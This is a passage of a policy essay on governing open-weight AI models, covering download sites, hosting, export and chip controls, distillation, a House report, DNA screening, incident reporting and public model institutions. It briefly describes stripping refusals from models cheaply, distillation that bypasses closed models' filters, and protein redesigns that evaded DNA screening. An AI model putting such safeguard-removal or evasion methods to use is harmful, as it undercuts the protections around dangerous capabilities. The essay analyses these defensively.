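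A law that requires testing but leaves the developer free to publish is easier to defend than a licence, although companies can also challenge laws that force them to publish reports. The provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable. They could last 45 days, during which a court could hear a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional but could not otherwise review the order. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that a judge decide promptly whenever officials hold back speech. If courts treat weights as speech, Congress could make the power easier to defend by letting a judge review an order within days.

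## Controls that still work after weights are public

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, but its users usually depend on other people. Most get the file from a download site, and many run it on rented chips. Someone who means harm may also need a victim with unpatched software or a company willing to sell them DNA. The people who run these sites, data centres and companies can refuse service, ask questions or call the police. Governments can also make the next open model harder to build.

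### Download sites

Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down as soon as they learn that it is harmful. Their staff can see the file, the uploader's description and any complaints, but not what people do with the model after downloading it.

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, an open model he had fine-tuned on more than 100 million posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies appeared elsewhere. The block kept the model from people who would have come across it later, but not from those who already had it or knew where to find a copy.

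Users can also move harmful models from one site to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models built to depict real people because payment companies had threatened to stop processing its customers' payments. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had moved them. Sites could prevent some of this by telling one another what they have removed.

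Hosting sites can most easily decide whether to remove a model when it has a single abusive purpose. A bill that the British government introduced in February 2025 proposed making it a crime to possess or share an AI tool designed to make sexual images of children. A site can apply a rule like that without restricting people who share other models.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of model copies with their refusals removed, often labelled "uncensored", and security staff use them for work that ordinary models refuse. A site that removed them all would inconvenience those users and send criminals to other sites. It would be more sensible to remove only uncensored copies of the few models that tests show can build working attacks.

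### Hosts and chip rental

Companies that host open-weight models know who is paying, and they can filter requests and close accounts. This stops criminals who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, such as the users of the LameHug malware, which depended on a hosted Qwen model.

Hosts differ in how much they check the models they offer. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves their safety to the customer. Z.ai's licence requires a security review only for the largest hosts.

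The essay proposes that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, write standards for trustworthy models, open or closed. Cloud companies would adopt them voluntarily at first, and federal buyers could later require them. American rules on protecting sensitive government information became binding on defence contractors this way. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

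Companies that rent out bare machines know much less. They have the customer's payment details and can measure how hard the chips are working, but they usually can't tell which model is running. Many customers choose them for that privacy. Identity checks would at least help the police after a crime. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024, but in December 2026 *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* was still urging Congress to require them.

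If these checks were aimed at foreign companies training frontier models, the threshold would be thousands of rented chips, but an attacker can run GLM-5.3 on eight. Lowering the threshold to eight would cover many university laboratories and start-ups, which would lose some privacy but could still download any model they liked.

### Where export law applies

US export law can require a licence before someone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

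On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was crude, but it worked immediately because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give the department clear power over remote access.

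Downloading published weights transfers a file, but export rules generally exempt material that is already public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the control excludes open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the department doesn't currently enforce the control even on closed models.

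Other countries would face similar problems. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that international control lists also generally exempt software in the public domain. Officials rarely see a file cross a border, so they have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove that someone broke the rules.

The United States could narrow its export-control exemption. Since 2020 it has kept certain files for making guns with 3D printers and similar machines under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, if the rule survived a free-speech challenge. But it would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish from China, or about copies already abroad. Another essay in Just Security expresses doubt that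 shutting down American open-weight development would even slow China.

### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than files because someone has to manufacture and ship them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese buyers in December 2025. The restrictions are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train next, and they don't affect models that are already public.

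These controls have leaked badly. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It also cites research by the Institute for Progress, which found that Chinese companies get a quarter of their computing power by renting chips remotely. (The two shares come from different studies, so it would be unwise to add them together.)

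The Commerce Department has tried to stop firms with headquarters in China from renting advanced computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to such firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental, so a chip exporter has to know whom a distant data centre will serve.

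It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed open models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models, partly because better algorithms need less computation. White House official Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot used restricted chips, some of them in Thailand, to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Moonshot got around the controls, but it also thought the chips were worth the trouble of doing so.

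Chip controls probably lengthen the lag between closed and open models somewhat, which gives defenders more time. But they are a poor way to limit hacking ability in particular. Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's large improvement by further training an existing base model, and a shortage of chips slows a harmless medical model as much as a dangerous one.

### The dispute over distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers.

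In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company has to look for patterns across many accounts to detect this. In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

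It is less clear whether this is theft. Most closed developers' terms forbid using outputs to build a competing model, so the companies may have broken a contract, and using false identities makes their conduct look worse. But American copyright generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says the better case against Chinese open models is a trade argument about dumping, which means selling goods below cost to damage a foreign industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over distillation, and China's commerce ministry said in October that it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

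Distillation also matters for safety, because a developer can copy a closed model's abilities without copying the filters and account checks around it. Companies that sell closed models can verify customers, limit suspicious accounts and share warnings with one another, none of which requires a ban on open weights. These measures would slow developers who depend heavily on distillation, but would not stop those who buy answers through resellers or improve their models by other means. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

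### The House report of 20 November

The allegations about distillation are central to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. They opened their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added DoorDash, a food delivery company. Over seven months the committees collected documents and test records from the three companies, received classified briefings and met privately with officials, researchers and AI developers. The 50-page report has a classified annex.

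American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, but this became public only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

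Second, the committees find that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Third, the committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress came from extracting abilities from American models, and that American companies also sell training data to Chinese developers.

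The fourth finding is that Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that developers have begun to charge large users. The fifth is that the risks are increasing. The committees cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The first two findings are the best supported, though evidence from three companies is too limited to show how common the practice is. The claim about dependence is less convincing. The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. But DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most uses to other models almost immediately, though one model might take up to six months to replace. The chairmen's better point is that people can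 rename a model and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

To address that problem, one of the report's twelve recommendations is an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees also want a standard for recording where models come from, regular government testing of Chinese models and a programme to build American open-weight models. They would bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work.

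The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). An inventory or a disclosure rule would leave everyone free to use the models and would help a company replace a faulty one quickly, but a label that says only "Chinese" doesn't tell customers whether the model is safe.

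### Whom a ban would stop

Amodei objected that a ban on Chinese models would not stop criminals, and the same objection applies to the committees' proposals. In the committees' own example, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American procurement rules would not have affected those attackers.

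Procurement rules can still protect the buyer. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. A government department has good reason to keep such a model away from a power grid, whether or not anyone intended the flaws. But the danger comes from how the model behaves, and a model from another country could have the same fault. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) therefore proposes mandatory safety testing for every model.

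The Commerce Department could go further and forbid American companies to host Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a power that the department used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and in January 2025 against Chinese technology in connected cars. The essay opposes a hurried ban but would allow restrictions based on published test results. A hosting ban could make misuse harder to detect, because some customers would move to foreign hosts or private machines, where American companies could not monitor them.

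### Repairing software before open models catch up

Defenders can also protect people by repairing software, screening DNA orders and reporting incidents. These measures can make attacks fail whether the attacker uses an open or closed model, and wherever the model runs. They don't restrict publishing or downloading weights.

Project Glasswing, announced by Anthropic on 7 April 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use the lag between closed and open models for defence. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

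Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. By then, Glasswing's partners had found thousands of flaws, but fixing them was much slower than finding them, as Anthropic's November figures for open-source projects showed. More funding for the people who check reports and write fixes would probably now do more good than another model that finds flaws.

Users must also install the repairs. Since November 2021 CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and federal civilian agencies usually have two weeks to fix newer ones. Hospitals and small companies can follow the same list but don't have to. CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so the list can't protect the first victims.

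### Screening orders for DNA

Someone building a virus from instructions would usually have to buy pieces of its DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If there is a match, they can ask who the customer is and why they need it, and refuse the order or contact the authorities. This screening could stop an attacker even if an open model had given them perfect instructions.

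Many companies that sell DNA screen orders voluntarily, but not always well. In an experiment reported in 2024, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Customers can also split an order between companies so that none receives enough to recognise the virus. Sharing information about suspicious orders would help with this, but screening would still miss people who make DNA on their own machines.

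AI can also help people evade screening. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used open-source design tools to rewrite 72 harmful proteins in more than 70,000 ways, and that screening programs missed many of the new versions. The researchers worked with the programs' makers on a fix before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work, and nobody had to withdraw the design tools.

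Screening orders for synthetic DNA works best if every seller has to do it, because otherwise a refused customer can go elsewhere. A US framework of April 2024 would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, an AI company might need a licence before a foreign scientist could see a model's most dangerous answers, which would make the model harder to test.

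### Reporting incidents

A victim's report can warn others before they are attacked in the same way. If the first South Korean bank to notice the intrusion had quickly shared details of the hacking tool, the others could have searched their own systems for it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72.

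Victims often don't know which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face reported July's intrusion to law enforcement, nobody had yet identified the models responsible, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. OpenAI later disclosed that the models were its own. If the intruder had been a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a rented machine, perhaps no developer could have identified it.

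Reports of an attack should record any evidence of which model the attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether it ran on a hosted service. The host could then search its logs and close the attacker's account, and a download site could look for the altered copy.

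## Public and shared institutions for open models

Companies make nearly all the capable open-weight models, and each company decides alone which tests to run and when to publish. Governments can set limits, but they rarely build models or repair them. A public or shared institution could train a model with public money and give the people who depend on it a say in its release. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) lists six groups that publish everything behind their models, including ones in Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Such groups have made useful models, but they are probably too far behind the best companies to have had to decide whether to withhold a dangerous one.

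### BLOOM, Apertus and Apache

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, came out of BigScience, an open collaboration that began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the people who ran Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that a public grant paid for the training, which took 384 GPUs about three and a half months. BigScience published the model's weights and code under a licence that restricted how people could use them.

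*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group of the same name made decisions. More than 1,200 people registered, though the organisers could trace direct contributions from only 365. There were 30 working groups, whose chairs held a call every two weeks. Each working group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone a decision affected before going ahead with it.

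BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not pay contributors. Volunteers could join easily, but when consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often put its own staff on the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those staff. The organised work ended in May 2022, BLOOM came out in July, and BigScience left no institution with a duty to maintain the model.

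Switzerland's Apertus has a more permanent home at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, which develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the initiative behind Apertus gets ten million GPU hours a year on the national supercomputer. The final training run used six million GPU hours, and the whole project used perhaps ten million. Sanders and Schneier value this computing time at $36 million to $100 million, assuming $6 to $10 per GPU hour. At $2 per hour, it would be worth $12 million to $20 million. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others spent less time on it.

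*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) releases the model's weights, its training code, the scripts for rebuilding its training data and copies of the model saved during training. The training data excludes documents whose owners opted out of AI training, even if the web page was copied before the opt-out. The licence is Apache 2.0, so companies can use the model freely.

The scientists make the decisions about Apertus and have deliberately kept politicians out of them. They wrote an eleven-article charter for the model's behaviour and surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who agreed with its principles 97 per cent of the time on average. That is encouraging, but the residents were commenting on a text the scientists had already drafted. Sanders and Schneier point out that the public has less control over Apertus than it may expect to have over an electricity or water company.

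The Apache Software Foundation, an American charity founded in 1999, gives authority to contributors. Companies sponsor it but get no votes in return. Individual members elect the board, and a committee of contributors runs each project. A new release needs at least three votes in favour from that committee, and more votes for than against.

In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, an Apache program used in a vast number of products. The volunteers who maintained it released a fix in December, learned it was incomplete, and released further fixes within days. Apache had a private channel for the report, people with authority to act, and an official version that everyone could install. An AI institution could copy all of this, although retraining a model costs far more than fixing a program.

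### Computing power and services after release

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that publishing weights does little by itself to give people access to AI. Running a large model takes GPUs and engineers, and companies often don't share the later training or the tools that make a model useful. Records of what users ask are also split among hosts, so nobody can use all of them to improve the next version. Tan and colleagues compare models to a library whose books are free, but which is so large that most people must pay a private guide to find anything.

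They want governments to fund running and improving models as well as training them. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities and national laboratories, would host and maintain the models, and private companies would make commitments on openness and safety. They argue that regulation can stop some harmful behaviour but doesn't ensure that anyone builds what the public needs.

Tan and colleagues call weights without this support "inert", which is too strong because commercial hosts already offer many open models cheaply. They reply that commercial hosts can change their terms and that developers can stop publishing. The point about developers is stronger, because if one host drops a published model, another can offer it. Public services are most useful for work that earns little profit, such as giving researchers access to a model's internal activity.

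Apertus already has some of these services. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, lets people use the model for free on computing power donated by Amazon, CSCS and national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Donors can stop giving, so the project is considering advertising and subscriptions. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) announced a separate service for Swiss academics in July, along with Apertus 1.5.

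Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the model had four million downloads in its first year, but that the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. One is in the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages.

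### European proposals of 2026

Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes steering some of that money to European open-weight developers, giving them customers instead of subsidies. Buyers could ask for European maintenance of open-source components and a way to leave a closed supplier. They could also prefer systems with published safety tests over equally capable ones without them. Developers who planned to publish their models could also get priority at the EU's public AI computing centres.

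The think tank opposes requiring governments always to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better. That is sensible, but it limits how much procurement policy can help open developers. The think tank also wants Europe to spend more on testing and incident monitoring, since a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models, as accidents did with nuclear power.

Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure* also favours using procurement, and proposes a levy on commercial AI systems to pay for public infrastructure. It questions whether Europe's planned AI "gigafactories" will make it independent or subsidise its existing dependence on others.

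At a summit in Lausanne, open-model developers discussed a coalition that some of them called a "NATO of AI". According to EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*, members would pool computing power where it made sense and share test methods, but keep building their own models. The coalition is only an idea so far, but members who share tests could also agree on safety limits.

### Rules a shared body could enforce

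A shared body would have no more power over downloaded copies than a company has. But it could decide what to publish and what to keep on its own servers, and set conditions for members who wanted early access.

Linux programmers already have an arrangement like this. Organisations that distribute Linux can join a private mailing list where researchers report flaws before the public hears about them. To join, a distributor needs a record of fixing flaws quickly and a willingness to help with the list's work. Members must keep the reports secret, but the list has long limited the secrecy to 14 days. An AI body could give security teams and vaccine researchers supervised use of a model's dangerous abilities on similar terms, and expel anyone who broke those terms. It would then have the boundaries and penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons, at least for the models on its servers.

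Members could also share the cost of a testing team, since few universities can afford to retrain a large model as an attacker would. Apertus has a small version of this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a manual review that every candidate version must pass before release, with early access for independent testers. The developers don't publish the criteria because these could help people with bad intentions, but anyone may request the report. A shared team would be more independent and could also test companies' models.

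To track incidents, the body could copy the CVE list, which has numbered publicly known software flaws since 1999 so that everyone can tell which one is being discussed. An AI register could number altered models and methods of defeating safeguards in the same way. It would need several funders to avoid the risk the CVE list faced in April 2025, when the American government's contract with the non-profit that runs the list came within a day of lapsing.

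Maintainers would then have a duty to investigate each report, publish a corrected model, and alert hosts and download sites. This should be a paid job. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work of maintaining a public model produces no papers and doesn't help a researcher get tenure.

### A vote on a model that fails a biology test

In an invented example, ten public laboratories train a model together and plan to publish everything. Before training begins, they agree that testers will remove the model's refusals and train it further in biology, and that the altered copy must then score below 40 per cent on finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. The altered copy scores 52 per cent, while the best model that anyone can already download scores 38 per cent after the same changes.

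Under the body's rules, a failed test stops the release automatically, and a board of nine can lift the stop. The laboratories appoint three members, users such as hospitals and small companies elect three, and the other three are specialists in biosecurity and public health who don't work for the laboratories. Publication needs six votes, including at least two from the specialists.

The laboratories' members argue that taxpayers paid for an open model and should get one. All three vote to publish, as do two of the users' members. The third user and all the specialists vote against, so the weights stay private. The board then decides who gets what:

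| Item | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including copies saved during training | Nobody outside the body | An attacker could remove the refusals and continue the training |
| Use of the model on the body's servers | Vetted researchers | The body can log their work and end their access |
| Test questions and the method of altering the model | Government AI safety institutes | They can check the result without helping attackers |
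| Training code, and data unrelated to the dangerous biology | Everyone | Others can study and reuse most of the work |
| A smaller version that passes the same test | Everyone | It stays within the limit |
| The test result, the votes and the reasons | Everyone | The public can judge the decision |

A fully open project would find some of this harder than a company would. A copy of the model saved late in training contains almost as much biological knowledge as the finished one, so the project would have to withhold those copies too. It would also have to withhold any dangerous training documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A project that promises complete openness should therefore announce these exceptions before it starts training.

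The laboratories could filter the data and retrain the model. If the original training used as much compute as Apertus, retraining would take six million GPU hours, or 60 per cent of the Swiss initiative's yearly allowance.

The rules also require a second vote after six months. If a company has by then published a model that scores 55, withholding this one protects people much less, and the specialists might reasonably change their minds. But they should report that the score has risen from 38, because a series of such decisions could defeat the purpose of a fixed limit.

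### Cost, free riding and rivals

Apertus is far from needing such a vote. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Mozilla puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at about four months. Artificialy finds version 1.5 much improved but still weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Schlag says that Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models.

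Computing power explains less of the gap than one might expect. By the usual estimate, the initial training of the larger Apertus model took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is close to the 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Z.ai's GLM-5, whose successors are among the best open-weight models. Z.ai used nearly twice as much text and a mixture-of-experts design, and later training greatly improved GLM-5.3. The Apertus team also limits itself to data it can use openly. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which chose Apertus for one of its own models, told Swissinfo that this restriction affects performance.

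A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would be much harder to pay for. At the rate Apertus achieved, it would take about 95 million GPU hours. That is nine and a half years of the Swiss allowance, or almost all of the national supercomputer's capacity for a year. It would cost about $190 million at $2 an hour and $570 million to $950 million at Sanders and Schneier's rates, not counting experiments or salaries.

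Several countries could together afford to train a frontier model. Current AI, a partnership founded at a Paris summit in 2025, is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. But its first project is to assemble a product from existing open-source parts, not to train such a model.

Each country would be tempted to let the others pay, since everyone can download the result. The body could reserve computing time, early access and a say over which languages to support for countries that contribute. Governments can also rely on models that companies give away. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then turned mostly to fine-tuning models from Google and Alibaba. That saves money, but Google and Alibaba don't disclose those models' training data.

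Shared decisions can be slow. BigScience had the supercomputer only for a fixed period, so its groups had to work in parallel on tasks they would rather have done in sequence. Some people at the Lausanne summit thought frontier training needs a small team that can decide quickly, while others wanted many contributors. A shared institution could let a small team run the training and leave only the release decision to a wider board.

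Large members could still dominate. At the Linux Foundation, unlike at Apache, the companies that pay the highest membership fee each get a seat on the board. The voting rules in the biology example would prevent the laboratories from forcing a release, but a country that supplied half the computing power could threaten to leave.

The body also could not bind companies outside it. While public models trail company models by a year or more, a company will usually have already published a model with the same dangerous ability, so a vote to withhold a public model would prevent little harm. Such votes would matter more if public models caught up or if leading companies joined. Shared testing and an incident register would be useful much sooner, because the body could test GLM-5.3 and warn the companies that host it even without a frontier model of its own.
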